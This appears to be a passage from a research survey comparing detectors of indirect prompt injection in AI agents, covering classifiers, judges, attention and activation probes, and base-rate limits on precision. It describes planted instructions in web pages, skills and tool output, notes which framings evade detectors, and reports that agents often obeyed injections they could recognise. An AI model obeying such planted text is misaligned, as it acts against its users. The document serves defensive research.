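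Some classifiers also respond more to harmful wording than to the presence of a planted instruction. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) placed harmlessly worded instructions inside ordinary documents, which makes them indirect injections. ProtectAI v2 gave them an average attack probability of 0.070, and the two versions of PromptGuard 2 averaged 0.005 and 0.003. PromptGuard 2's scores rose with the harmfulness of the instruction but barely changed when the instruction moved into a document. Such a classifier may therefore miss a request to send the weekly figures to an attacker's address, because nothing in the wording is harmful.

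### A language model as the judge

A general-purpose language model can do the same job without special training if the prompt explains what to look for. It can also take the user's request into account. Liu gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B the user's request and one tool output, and asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The score was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the first word of the answer.

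Knowing the request did not make up for the judges' lack of training. At a 1% false-positive rate, the two judges caught 57% and 55% of the AgentDojo attacks, fewer than the best classifiers. On BIPIA they caught 15% and 8%. Many of BIPIA's attacks ask for an unrelated task or change how the model answers, for example by making it write the text backwards, rather than asking for a consequential action. Liu found that a judge's results depend heavily on which of these goals it is asked about. Both models were small, and Liu had compressed them further, so these results are weak evidence of what a leading model could do.

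Running a large model on every tool reply would be slow. In *Spider-Sense* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the agent's own instructions require it to mark content that looks risky, and only marked content goes to the scanner. The scanner embeds that content and compares it with stored examples of known attacks. If one is similar enough, the scanner returns a result at once; otherwise, a language model examines the content alongside the nearest examples. The whole process added 8.3% to the agent's running time.

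The comparison with stored attacks can settle a case only by finding a match, so any harmless content the agent marks must go to the slower model. Most of the savings must therefore come from content the agent never marks, and any injection in that content goes unchecked. To measure false alarms, Yu and colleagues included 153 harmless cases that resemble attacks, such as a request to check the syntax of a suspicious web address.

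### Comparing each sentence with the task

If a scanner only judges a document as a whole, the agent can't know which parts are still usable. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) presents SONAR, which compares every sentence with the user's request, deletes those that do not fit, and outputs the shortened text.

SONAR makes the comparison with a natural language inference model, a small network trained to estimate whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For the user's request I and a sentence Sᵢ, it computes two numbers:

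aᵢ = P(I implies Sᵢ) − P(I contradicts Sᵢ)

cᵢ = P(Sᵢ contradicts I)

Suppose the user wants a summary of a company report. The request neither implies nor contradicts a sentence about revenue, so both numbers should be near zero. A sentence that orders the model to do something else instead should contradict the request, which makes aᵢ negative and cᵢ high. SONAR combines the two into a suspicion score:

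qᵢ = z(cᵢ) + z(−aᵢ)

z is the number of standard deviations above the document's average. In a technical manual where most sentences have a cᵢ of about 0.02, a sentence with 0.20 stands out, although a fixed threshold of 0.50 would miss it. SONAR selects sentences whose suspicion score is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average. It also selects any sentence that the inference model rates as at least 50% likely to be an instruction or command.

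An injection often runs over several sentences, so SONAR extends the deletion to neighbours that also fit the request badly or are closely linked in meaning to a selected sentence. Without this step, attacks that tell the model to ignore its task succeeded 25% of the time in Datta and colleagues' tests, compared with 1.4% for the full system.

SONAR was tested on three collections, BIPIA, AlpacaFarm and Open-Prompt-Injection. On AlpacaFarm, with Llama 3 8B as the model under attack, at most 2% of each of the four kinds of attack succeeded. BIPIA's coding questions were harder, and 15% of attacks succeeded. SONAR is fast, taking between 0.04 and 0.33 seconds per prompt, because the inference model does not have to write an answer.

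SONAR deletes the most suspicious sentence even when nothing in a document stands out. On clean AlpacaFarm texts, this lowered the share of tasks that the models carried out by about four percentage points on average. The deletions could do more harm than that, because Datta and colleagues measured whether a model still did the user's task, not whether its answer was factually correct, so a summary that left out the one important figure could still pass.

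These clean texts were also short, averaging 2.2 sentences. In a text of two or three sentences, no score can be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the threshold never selects anything, and only the check for commands and the automatic deletion can act. This may partly explain why changing the threshold did not affect the results. Datta and colleagues attribute the lack of effect to a wide gap between the scores of harmless and injected sentences.

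None of the three collections tests an agent that calls tools. The check for commands would probably cause problems for such an agent when it reads a to-do list, because nearly every item is a command. SONAR always keeps at least one sentence, but it could still remove other tasks that the user presumably wanted done.

### Finding the text behind an action

A short injection is also easy to miss among the thousands of harmless words in a long document. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) waits until the agent proposes an action, then looks for the passages that most influenced that action.

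To find them, AgentWatcher uses attention weights, which indicate how much a language model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. It averages the weights between each token of the external text and the proposed action, over all the model's layers. It then slides a window of ten tokens along the text:

S(i) = (1/10) × (attention to token i + … + attention to token i + 9)

AgentWatcher takes the window with the highest score, along with the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after it, and repeats this until it has three separate passages. The next stage receives at most 630 tokens, however long the original text is. If the agent runs on a closed model, a separate open-weight model can supply the weights. AgentWatcher uses them only to choose passages, unlike probes that look for an injection in the hidden states.

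A second language model then reads the passages, a short summary of the user's task, the proposed action and a list of rules. It outputs a brief explanation, a yes or no, and a copy of the injected text if it finds any. Under the rules, text is an injection if it diverts the agent from the user's task, adds an extra request or is disguised as a system message. The exceptions are instructions the task requires and content from a source the user named. For instance, if the user asks the agent to read an email from Alice, Alice's instructions are not an injection.

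That last exception should prevent many false alarms on to-do lists and bills. Taken literally, it would also allow a line that an attacker had added to the bill the user named. An operator can edit the rules, but any exception broad enough to let the agent follow instructions in a document will also cover some forged documents.

On 200 AgentDojo cases with GPT-4o mini as the agent, two kinds of attack each succeeded 22% of the time without a defence. AgentWatcher cut these rates to 1% and 0%, while the agent completed 71% of user tasks, down from 73%. Wang and colleagues also tested it on three other agent benchmarks and six collections of long texts. When the task was to summarise government reports, a direct attack succeeded 86% of the time without a defence, 80% with PIGuard and 6% with AgentWatcher.

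Most of this protection seems to come from the second model and its rules rather than from the choice of passages. A version that gave the second model the whole text did just as well against attacks on AgentDojo and on the government reports. Choosing passages helped more with code completion, where it lowered the success rate of direct attacks from 10% to 3%.

Each check took 8.2 seconds, so Wang and colleagues recommend running AgentWatcher only before risky actions, such as shell commands. They also describe a false alarm that would be hard to prevent with a rule. The user wanted to buy a set of pencils, and the agent came across an email in which Alice asked for a replacement light bulb and gave her account details to pay for it. AgentWatcher flagged the email as an injection, but the benchmark counts it as harmless. Either label is defensible if we don't know what the user and Alice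 had agreed.

### Injections from live websites

Researchers wrote most of the attacks in these tests, and real attackers may write differently. For *BrowseSafe++* (October 2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues collected most of their injections from live websites, starting with pages that a browser agent in public use had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Several members of the team work at Perplexity, the company behind the Comet browser.

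| Stage | Pages remaining |
|---|---:|
| Candidate pages | 1,152,315 |
| After removing duplicates | 1,092,957 |
| Confirmed as containing an injection | 58,036 |
| After rewriting to protect privacy | 48,092 |
| After checks on every view of the page | 33,561 |
| After final checks | 32,187 |

A language-model classifier had flagged about 603,000 of the candidate pages while the agent was in use. The rest came from a daily sample of up to 3,000 pages that matched at least one of 25 regular expressions. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash twice each whether a page contained an injection, and kept the page if at least four of the six answers were yes. After deduplication, 5.3% of the pages passed.

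The 5.3% is a share of candidate pages that had already looked suspicious to one of the two filters, so it does not measure how common injections are on the web. It does not measure the classifier's precision either, because some candidates only matched a pattern. Even if the classifier had flagged every confirmed page, its precision over distinct pages, as judged by the vote, would be no more than about 11%. The vote is imperfect, and the collection leaves out injections that the filters or the three models missed.

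For each confirmed page, a language model replaced names, addresses and prose with invented equivalents but left the injection unchanged. Chen and colleagues then made two copies of the rewritten page, one with the injection and one without. They added 6,488 pairs based on an earlier collection, BrowseSafe, for a total of 38,675, of which 9,175 are for testing. The full set covers twelve kinds of website, including news, shared documents and forums. In about a quarter of the pairs, the injection and the page have no language in common, most often because the injection is in English and the page is in another language.

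The two pages in a pair differ only in the injection, so a detector gains nothing by recognising a topic, a layout or a type of website. The clean copy also keeps all the page's legitimate instructions, so it works as a hard negative. However, the rewriting may have introduced another clue, because a language model rewrote nearly all the prose on both pages but left the injection untouched. A detector could learn to notice this change of style, which would not help it on a real website.

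### Training on pairs

Chen and colleagues used 29,500 pairs to train BrowseSafe-Guard, which consists of two classifiers with 0.8 billion parameters each, one for text and one for screenshots. For an attacked page x⁺ and its clean copy x⁻, training minimises

L = ½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

Here f is the classifier's raw score, which is positive when the classifier rates a page as more likely attacked than clean. BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong classification, applied to each page separately. The last term ranks the two pages, and is small when the attacked page scores higher than its copy by more than the margin m and grows as the gap shrinks. For the text classifier, m is 0.5 and the weight λ is 0.75.

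Softplus(u) is ln(1 + eᵘ). If the attacked page scores 2 and the clean copy scores −1, the ranking term before weighting is ln(1 + e^(−2.5)), or about 0.08. If both pages score 2 because they contain the same alarming but harmless notice, the term is ln(1 + e^(0.5)), or about 0.97. Since the notice is on both pages, training can reduce the term only by making the classifier respond to the injection. The ranking term is not enough on its own, because in use the classifier has to judge a single page with no clean copy to compare.

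During training, the text classifier reads the part of the page around the injection and the matching part of the clean copy. In use, the location of any injection is unknown, so the classifier scores overlapping stretches of 512 tokens and gives the page the highest of those scores.

### How BrowseSafe-Guard compares with larger models

Chen and colleagues gave sixteen language models the same test pages and a written policy on what counts as an injection, but not the user's task. Each page came in three text formats: HTML, the page's source code; Markdown, a simplified text version; and the accessibility tree, a structured list of page elements that browsers provide to screen readers.

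| Detector | F1, HTML | F1, Markdown | F1, accessibility tree | False-positive rate, HTML | False-positive rate, Markdown | False-positive rate, accessibility tree |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 0.983 | 0.933 | 0.930 | 1.4% | 7.4% | 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.916 | 0.913 | 0.916 | 14.3% | 15.1% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.893 | 0.890 | 0.897 | 21.0% | 21.2% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.889 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 22.7% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
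| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.882 | 0.895 | 0.874 | 25.3% | 21.0% | 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.865 | 0.849 | 0.844 | 4.0% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.198 | 0.262 | 0.234 | 1.4% | 6.5% | 4.7% |

BrowseSafe-Guard had the highest F1 score in every format, but Claude Opus 5.5 flagged fewer clean pages in Markdown and in the accessibility tree. On HTML, Opus 5.5 missed about a fifth of the attacks, while GPT-6 Astra missed under 4% but flagged more than three times as many clean pages. Part of the difference is how readily each model flags a page. Chen and colleagues also report results for BrowseSafe-Guard at a stricter threshold, where its false-positive rate was about 1% in all three formats and its F1 scores were 0.982, 0.906 and 0.904, better than Opus 5.5 on both measures.

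BrowseSafe-Guard had an advantage in this comparison because its training pages were collected and rewritten in the same way as the test pages, while the language models had only the written policy. Liu's results for PIGuard show how much worse a classifier can perform when the text changes form, so an operator should not expect these scores on other kinds of tool output.

Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer for 25% to 30% of the pages. On HTML, it refused 42% of the attacked pages and 18% of the clean ones. Its false-positive rate on HTML was 6.5% excluding refusals and 23.6% counting them as alerts. An operator would have to choose whether to treat a refusal as an alert, because the agent needs a decision on every page.

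BrowseSafe-Guard's text classifier costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages on a rented graphics processor, compared with $18.95 to $180.61 for the frontier models at list prices. The classifier takes 0.08 to 0.21 seconds per page, depending on the format.

### The same page in different formats

BrowseSafe-Guard's F1 score is about five points higher on HTML than on the other two text formats. Every format in the test contains the same full injection, so the markup around it probably provides extra clues. Some of these clues, such as code that hides text from visitors, would be useful on real pages. Others might come from the way Chen and colleagues inserted the injections.

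The prompted models also missed more attacks in Markdown, especially when the wording was less blunt. Recall was 14 to 16 points lower than in the other formats for attacks that claim to change the user's preferences, advertise a new tool or give the model a new role. It was only 4 points lower for attacks that openly tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions.

A scanner can catch more attacks by checking each page in several formats. GPT-OSS 20B found 73.7% of the attacks in its best single format and 87.7% when an alert in any of the three formats counted as a detection. But a clean page would then have three chances to cause a false alarm, and GPT-OSS already flagged between 15% and 35% of clean pages in each format.

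Some agents work from screenshots, so a scanner must first read the text in the image. Chen and colleagues tested four prompted models and BrowseSafe-Guard's second classifier on full-page screenshots.

| Detector | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 0.933 | 6.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.787 | 28.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.648 | 33.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.375 | 6.7% |
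| Qwen3-VL 30B | 0.345 | 12.5% |

GPT-5.4 nano had reached 0.784 on its best text format, so a model that does well on text can still do poorly on images. Flash-Lite lost much less, falling from 0.832 to 0.787. The test left out the strongest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so it does not show how much of its lead on screenshots BrowseSafe-Guard would keep against them.

### Models that flag an injection and follow it anyway

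Chen and colleagues also used fifteen of the sixteen models as agents. They gave each one a user's task and the attacked page, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the agent's answer or tool calls followed the injection. The agents followed it in 11,035 cases in total. In 8,182 of these (74.15%), the model that followed the injection also flagged the page as an attack in a separate classification test.

The 74% covers only cases where an injection worked, so it is not the share of recognisable injections that the models followed. Of all attacked pages with valid results in both tests, GPT-6 Astra both flagged and followed the injection on 1.6%, GPT-5.5 on 2.0%, Claude Opus 5.5 on 15.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.7%. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, missed the injection and followed it on 19% of pages.

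The setup made agents more likely to be recorded as following injections, because they were instructed to carry out every necessary step without asking for confirmation and the judge counted even partial movement towards the attacker's goal. The injections were fixed texts, although Chen and colleagues built a separate tool, BrowseSafe-Adapt, to revise them after each failure. But all the models worked under the same conditions, so the setup does not explain why Sonnet 5 often followed injections that it could identify, while GPT-5.5 rarely did.

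A likely explanation is that the classification prompt asks directly about injections, while an agent working on a task isn't asked to look for them. If so, having the same model classify each page before the agent reads it could catch many of these attacks. With Sonnet 5, that check would also flag about 21% of clean pages in Markdown.

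## What do signals inside the model add?

Many of the models tested in *BrowseSafe++* followed injections that they could identify when asked about them directly. If the information that reveals an injection is already inside the model while it works, an operator with access to the model's internals may be able to read that information without asking the model, before it writes anything.

### What there is to read

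A language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, its activations, which each layer updates in turn. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one token to another. For every token, a head divides an attention weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it. The last token of the prompt is the most useful to a detector because the model computes the first word of its output there and can use information from the whole prompt.

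The simplest way to read activations is a linear probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples:

P(injection) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one token and one layer, w and b are learned numbers, and σ turns the result into a probability. Training a probe does not change the model. Researchers can train a probe for any property they can label, so two probes on the same model may measure different things.

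In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to detect whether a text contains an inserted instruction. They took 10,000 clean texts, made 10,000 contaminated ones by inserting instructions, and ran them all through Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a separate probe on the last token's activations at each layer and kept the layer that did best on held-out examples. PIShield wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean texts on average and missed 1.4% of attacks, and each check took about 0.03 seconds.

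PIShield reads only the external text, not the user's request, so it treats any instruction as suspicious. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that it may raise false alarms on data that legitimately contains instructions. Most of their clean test texts were exam questions or passages used for question answering, so the 0.5% false alarm rate is weak evidence of how often PIShield would flag bills and to-do lists.

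### Attention moving away from the user

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, compare how much the last token draws on the user's instruction and on the data. They found that in certain heads, a successful injection pulls attention away from the instruction, which they call the distraction effect. To find these heads, they used 30 harmless sentences and the same sentences with a crude injection added. They kept a head only if

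μ(clean) − 4σ(clean) > μ(attacked) + 4σ(attacked)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the head's attention to the instruction. Only about 0.3% of the heads in Llama 3 8B passed. In the released code, each of these heads gets a focus score:

focus = A(instruction) / [A(instruction) + A(data)]

A is the total attention to that part of the prompt. For example, if a head gives 0.3 to the instruction and 0.1 to the data, its focus is 0.75. If an injection reverses the two amounts, the focus falls to 0.25. Attention Tracker averages the focus over the selected heads and raises an alarm when the average is low. On two collections of short prompts, its AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00 for all five models tested.

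Attention Tracker did far worse on agents. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, ran it with the same five models on banking and Slack tasks from AgentDojo, and the average AUROC was 0.57, close to guessing. Choosing the heads with AgentDojo examples raised the average only to 0.62. One reason is that attacks did not always draw attention away from the user's request. In the smallest model, about 42% of heads gave the request a larger share of attention under attack, and Attention Tracker ignores such heads.

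Kawasaki and Lee then used every head, giving each a positive or negative weight. Their version reached 0.94 when trained on AgentDojo, but no more than 0.65 when trained on other data. They had only 51 AgentDojo samples, so these figures are rough. The length of tool replies is another likely cause of the trouble. Zou and colleagues found that Attention Tracker flagged almost none of the harmless texts in four collections of short texts, but 98% to 99% of those in two collections of long documents.

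### Which role, and whether there was exposure

The role probes described earlier estimate whether the model treats a passage as the user's words, a tool's output or its own reasoning. Ye and colleagues applied them to real conversations on four open models. The probes still gave text written in a user's style an average probability of 76% to 88% of being the user's when its tags marked it as tool output.

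Ye and colleagues also tested whether the probe's score for how much a command resembles the user's words predicts attack success. They placed the same command in web pages with 212 different framings and ran 1,000 attempts. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest scores and 70% in the group with the highest. They leave open whether a mismatch between the tag and the measured role would be a good way to detect attacks. A coworker's polite request in an email would presumably produce a mismatch too, causing a false alarm.

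Exposure probes have a narrower aim, to detect whether the latest tool reply contained an injection. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, recorded agents working on AgentDojo. They labelled each point where the agent was about to respond by whether the latest tool reply contained an injection, regardless of whether the agent then obeyed it. They trained linear probes on eight combinations of task suite, attack and system prompt, and tested them on 16 combinations in which the suite, attack and prompt were all new.

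The probes' AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979 on eight open models, ranging from 2 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion (Kimi-K3). Dong and colleagues picked each model's best layer using the same test data, which makes these figures slightly too high. But the Qwen3-8B probe also scored 0.965 on data from two other agent benchmarks without retraining.

To find out what the probes respond to, they took 128 statements and, for each one, put a two-option question at the start of the model's reasoning and measured the probability of each answer. They then looked for the statements that best matched both the probe's scores and the true labels. The general statement that an injection risk was present was never the best match. On Qwen3-8B, the best match was the statement that a tool's output contained a directive about how to respond. That also describes many harmless documents, so such a probe may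 have trouble with to-do lists, as PIShield does.

An agent may not resist an injection even when a probe detects it. Gupta and Tembey cite a breakdown of 634 Qwen3-8B turns in which the exposure probe correctly flagged an injection. In 47% of these turns, the agent recognised the risk in its written reasoning but took no defensive action. In another 31%, it never mentioned the risk in its reasoning.

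Dong and colleagues therefore used the probe to decide when to begin the model's reasoning with a short warning. On hard AgentDojo cases, this cut the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%. With no attack, the agent completed 69% of its tasks when the probe decided whether to add the warning, compared with 54% when the warning was always added.

### Five signals on the same attacks

These detectors had all been tested on different data, often with different definitions of success. Gupta and Tembey adapted five methods to one prompt format, with a trusted task followed by external content. They tested each method on the attacks described earlier (2,000 per model, of which 800 succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma) and on 1,000 harmless controls in the same format.

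GPT-5.6-luna judged in two separate passes whether each response had materially obeyed the injection, and a third pass settled disagreements and doubtful cases. The detectors never had access to these verdicts.

The fifth method, J-Lens, translates a model's activations into words the model may be about to use. Gupta and Tembey trained a classifier on how prominently words such as "injection", "fake" and "fraud" came up.

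| AUROC | Qwen, all attacks | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, all attacks | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Attention Tracker | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.707 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.836 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.683 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.707 | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| PIShield | 0.793 | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.935 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
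| J-Lens | 0.811 | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.711 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

Every figure compares attacks with the same harmless controls. Attention Tracker was best at separating successful attacks from harmless prompts on both models, and PIShield was best at separating failed attacks. The exposure and role probes also did better on successful attacks, while J-Lens did better on failed ones.

Gupta and Tembey suggest that the detectors measure two different things. PIShield and J-Lens pick up signs that the model has registered an injection. A blatant injection produces strong signs but is easy to resist, so the signal can be strongest when the attack fails. Attention Tracker measures how much the planted text contributes to the response, which is closer to measuring whether the model obeys it.

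The overall scores hide this difference. The overall AUROC is an average of the AUROCs for successful and failed attacks, weighted by the number of attacks in each group. On Qwen, Attention Tracker and PIShield are practically tied at 0.79 because 40% of the attacks succeeded. Attention Tracker would have scored higher than PIShield if more had succeeded, and lower if fewer had. On Gemma, PIShield would have kept its lead until about 84% of attacks succeeded.

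Gupta and Tembey report similar evidence from BASIS, a system with one probe for whether an injection is present and another for whether it will succeed. The first probe detected injections perfectly, but its AUROC was only 0.707 for telling successful attacks from failed ones. The second, trained on outcomes, reached 0.953. An operator who wants to know whether an agent is about to obey an injection should probably train a detector on that outcome rather than rely on one that detects only the injection's presence.

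### How far the comparison goes

The successful and failed attacks may also differ in wording, length or source, and a detector could be responding to those differences. Some successful attacks had failed at first and worked only after Gupta and Tembey strengthened them with a standard addition. The strengthened attacks make up 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma, so a detector that reacted to the addition would seem good at finding successful attacks there. On Qwen they make up only 53 of 800, yet Attention Tracker's advantage on successful attacks is just as large, so the addition can't explain the whole pattern.

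The adaptations are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to rank the original methods:

- PIShield normally reads the external text alone. Here it read the trusted task as well, which is itself an instruction, and it had 680 pairs of training examples instead of 20,000 texts.
- The role probe measured how much the planted text resembled a system prompt. Ye and colleagues had measured its resemblance to the user's words.
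- The exposure probe learned from AgentDojo's long traces but was tested on single prompts.
- J-Lens used the first 20 tokens of the response, so this version could not have stopped the model before it started writing.

Attention Tracker's lead may not carry over to agents either. It reached 0.949 on prompts with a clear boundary between the task and the content, but Kawasaki and Lee got only 0.57 with it on AgentDojo. Part of the gap may arise because they included attacks that would have failed, which Attention Tracker detects poorly.

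### When harmless text is made of instructions

Agent skills are an extreme case of legitimate instructions in external content. A skill is a file that tells an agent how to do a type of task, and users often install skills written by other people. An attacker who hides an instruction in a skill can affect every task that uses it. *RouteGuard* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) counted 1.9 instruction words per 100 tokens in harmless skills, compared with 0.6 in the harmless content of BIPIA. A detector that only checks whether a text contains instructions therefore can't distinguish malicious skills from harmless ones.

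RouteGuard divides the skill file into sections and adds short prompts, such as one about whether to use the skill. It measures whether attention from the response concentrates on one section and whether the response's activations are closer to that section than to the trusted instructions. A classifier combines the two signals.

In the hardest cases, the malicious instruction was in the skill's description, which is supposed to guide the agent. RouteGuard found 64% of these with 93% precision. None of the seven rival skill scanners found more than 35%. On a collection of real skills, however, RouteGuard had 58% recall and 64% precision, while one rival had 60% recall and 57% precision.

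Xiao and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.88 for the description cases, but F1 cannot exceed the average of precision and recall, which is 0.79 here. The correct value is about 0.76, the same as for attention alone. So the results support using internal signals on skills, but they do not support combining the two in these cases.

### Is the probe reading the attack or something else?

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples. Besides changing the meaning of a text, a planted instruction makes it longer and puts new content in a particular place. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, tested this with a model that reads screenshots of web pages. They added banners with malicious instructions, and a probe separated the attacked screenshots from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998.

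They then replaced the malicious words with gibberish in the same font, size and position. The same probe again scored 0.998 against clean screenshots, and it could not distinguish the malicious banners from the gibberish (0.489). It distinguished malicious banners from harmless instructions somewhat better (0.718), so it may have detected some of the meaning. A detector that reacts to any banner text would still be a poor safeguard for an agent that browses pages full of advertisements.

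The probe scored only 0.705 on instructions planted in the page's text and 0.771 on those in tool replies, while a classifier with four simple features, mostly about length and position, scored 1.000 on both. Li and colleagues point out that this comparison is partly an artefact, because one feature measured how much longer the prompt was than its own clean version, which no operator would have. The study covers one model and only 20 test trajectories, so it shows that a near-perfect score can be misleading but doesn't establish that all probes fail this way.

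Probes can also learn which dataset a prompt came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained probes on 18 datasets and compared ordinary testing, where every dataset contributes training examples, with testing on a dataset left out of training. Ordinary testing inflated AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 points, depending on the model. Kawasaki and Lee found a larger drop. Their probe on the last layer's activations averaged only 0.58 when trained on one dataset and tested on another, while their weighted attention method averaged 0.79.

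Dong and colleagues reply that more training data reduces the problem, since the gap between training and held-out scores narrowed as they enlarged the training set. Their results on new attacks, tasks and benchmarks are the best evidence so far that a probe can learn something general. But the exposure probe that Gupta and Tembey trained on AgentDojo scored only 0.836 on Qwen and 0.683 on Gemma in the new prompt format. A stricter test would insert harmless text of the same length in the same place, as Li and colleagues did with their banners.

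### Who can use these signals

Customers of closed models normally can't read any of these signals. Even with an open model, reading attention takes a lot of memory. Attention Tracker needs the full table of attention weights, which the software that makes models fast avoids storing. With a prompt of 2,048 tokens, Kawasaki and Lee measured peak memory of 9.6 gigabytes, up from 1.7, whereas a classifier on activations needed only 2.2. The table grows with the square of the prompt's length, though a version that kept only the last token's weights would avoid most of this memory use.

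An operator whose agent runs on a closed model can pass the same text through a small open model and examine that model's activations instead. PIShield is designed to allow this, and Dong and colleagues found that a probe on Qwen3-8B detected injections in other models' traces about as well as probes on those models did. The small model's activations can reveal that an injection is present, but they don't show whether the agent is about to follow it, because the agent's model may resist an instruction that the small model would follow, or the reverse.

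## Why do detectors with high test scores raise mostly false alerts?

Attacks were common in most of the test sets described so far but are probably rare in everyday use, so a detector that did well in testing can raise far more false alerts than true ones. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi et al., 2026) measured this effect. It also tested what happens when an agent gets new tools and when a detector trained on one benchmark is used on another.

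### From attack rate to precision

Precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, depends on the attack rate π, the recall R and the false-positive rate F. Out of N sessions, πN are attacked, and the detector flags πRN of them. It also flags (1 − π)FN of the harmless sessions. N cancels out, which leaves

precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F]

Abbasi and colleagues count a session as attacked only if the hijacking succeeded. One of their detectors is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of a trace and turns the total into a probability. The features are how often the agent called each tool and ten measures of its behaviour, such as the number of calls and the length of the tools' replies. On AgentDrift, its AUROC is 0.879. With a threshold chosen to catch 80% of the hijackings in the training data, it had a recall of 0.771 and a false-positive rate of 0.192 on the test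 data. In 1,000 sessions with an attack rate of 2%, that would mean:

| | Sessions | Share flagged | Alerts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hijacked | 20 | 77.1% | 15 |
| Harmless | 980 | 19.2% | 188 |

The precision is 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. On the test set, where half the traces are hijacked, the same detector at the same threshold has a precision of 0.80.

The AUROC gives no warning of this, because it compares one attack with one harmless case at a time and so doesn't depend on the attack rate. The ratio of true alerts to false ones is more informative:

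true alerts / false alerts = [π / (1 − π)] × (R / F)

For this detector, R/F is about 4. At a 2% attack rate, there are 49 harmless sessions for every hijacked one, so R/F would have to be 49 for half the alerts to be true. With the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1.6%, or about 0.08% at an attack rate of 0.1%.

Abbasi and colleagues made the same calculation for other detectors on AgentDrift. The call-sequence detector is a small neural network that reads the tool names in order and the ten measures of behaviour. The text classifier is a logistic regression on the words in every step.

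| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% attack rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 0.054 |
| Behaviour and tools | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 0.076 |
| Call sequence | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 0.238 |
| Text classifier | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 1.000 |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 0.073 |
| AlignmentCheck, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 0.054 |

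The text classifier's perfect precision mostly reflects how AgentDrift was generated, as its results on another benchmark will show. DriftNet's precision was 98% on Pinjari and Saint-Germain's test set, but the formula gives about 58% at an attack rate of 2%.

### How rare are attacks?

The 2% is an illustration. Abbasi and colleagues tried rates from 1% to 10%, and their test set was too small to go lower.

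The best large count of hidden instructions on the open web suggests that they are much rarer than that. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. After manual checks, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. This isn't the rate at which agents are attacked, because the search missed injections that use other wording, agents don't visit pages at random, and an injection on a page may fail. On most of the pages, the site's own operator had added the text. Still, the share is far below the 5.3% of preselected pages confirmed for *BrowseSafe++*.

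The search is also an example of the base-rate problem. Of the 20,350 pages the phrases matched, 10,674 were false matches, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The false-positive rate was less than one in 100,000, yet more than half of the matches were false.

Scanners for planted text have the same problem. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) trained a classifier that reached an F1 score of 0.988 on held-out prompts. The paper calculated that the classifier's precision would be 0.893 if one prompt in ten were an injection, but only 0.070 if one in a thousand were.

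Published tests of trace detectors use much higher attack rates than these. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations, including those of TraceAegis, Praetor, Agent-Sentry, DriftNet, Skynet and LlamaFirewall. In the test sets that contained both normal and anomalous samples, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied that share, and only four reported a measure that doesn't depend on a single threshold, such as AUROC. The audit was not a systematic review, so it may have missed some work.

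### Which harmless sessions are in the test?

Precision also depends on what the harmless sessions are like. The detector that uses behaviour and tools flags 11.8% of AgentDrift's benign traces but 38.7% of its hard negatives. If hard negatives make up a share h of the harmless traces, the false-positive rate is

F = (1 − h) × 0.118 + h × 0.387

| Harmless traces | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% attack rate |
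|---|---:|---:|
| Benign only | 11.8% | 0.117 |
| 27% hard negatives, as in the test | 19.2% | 0.076 |
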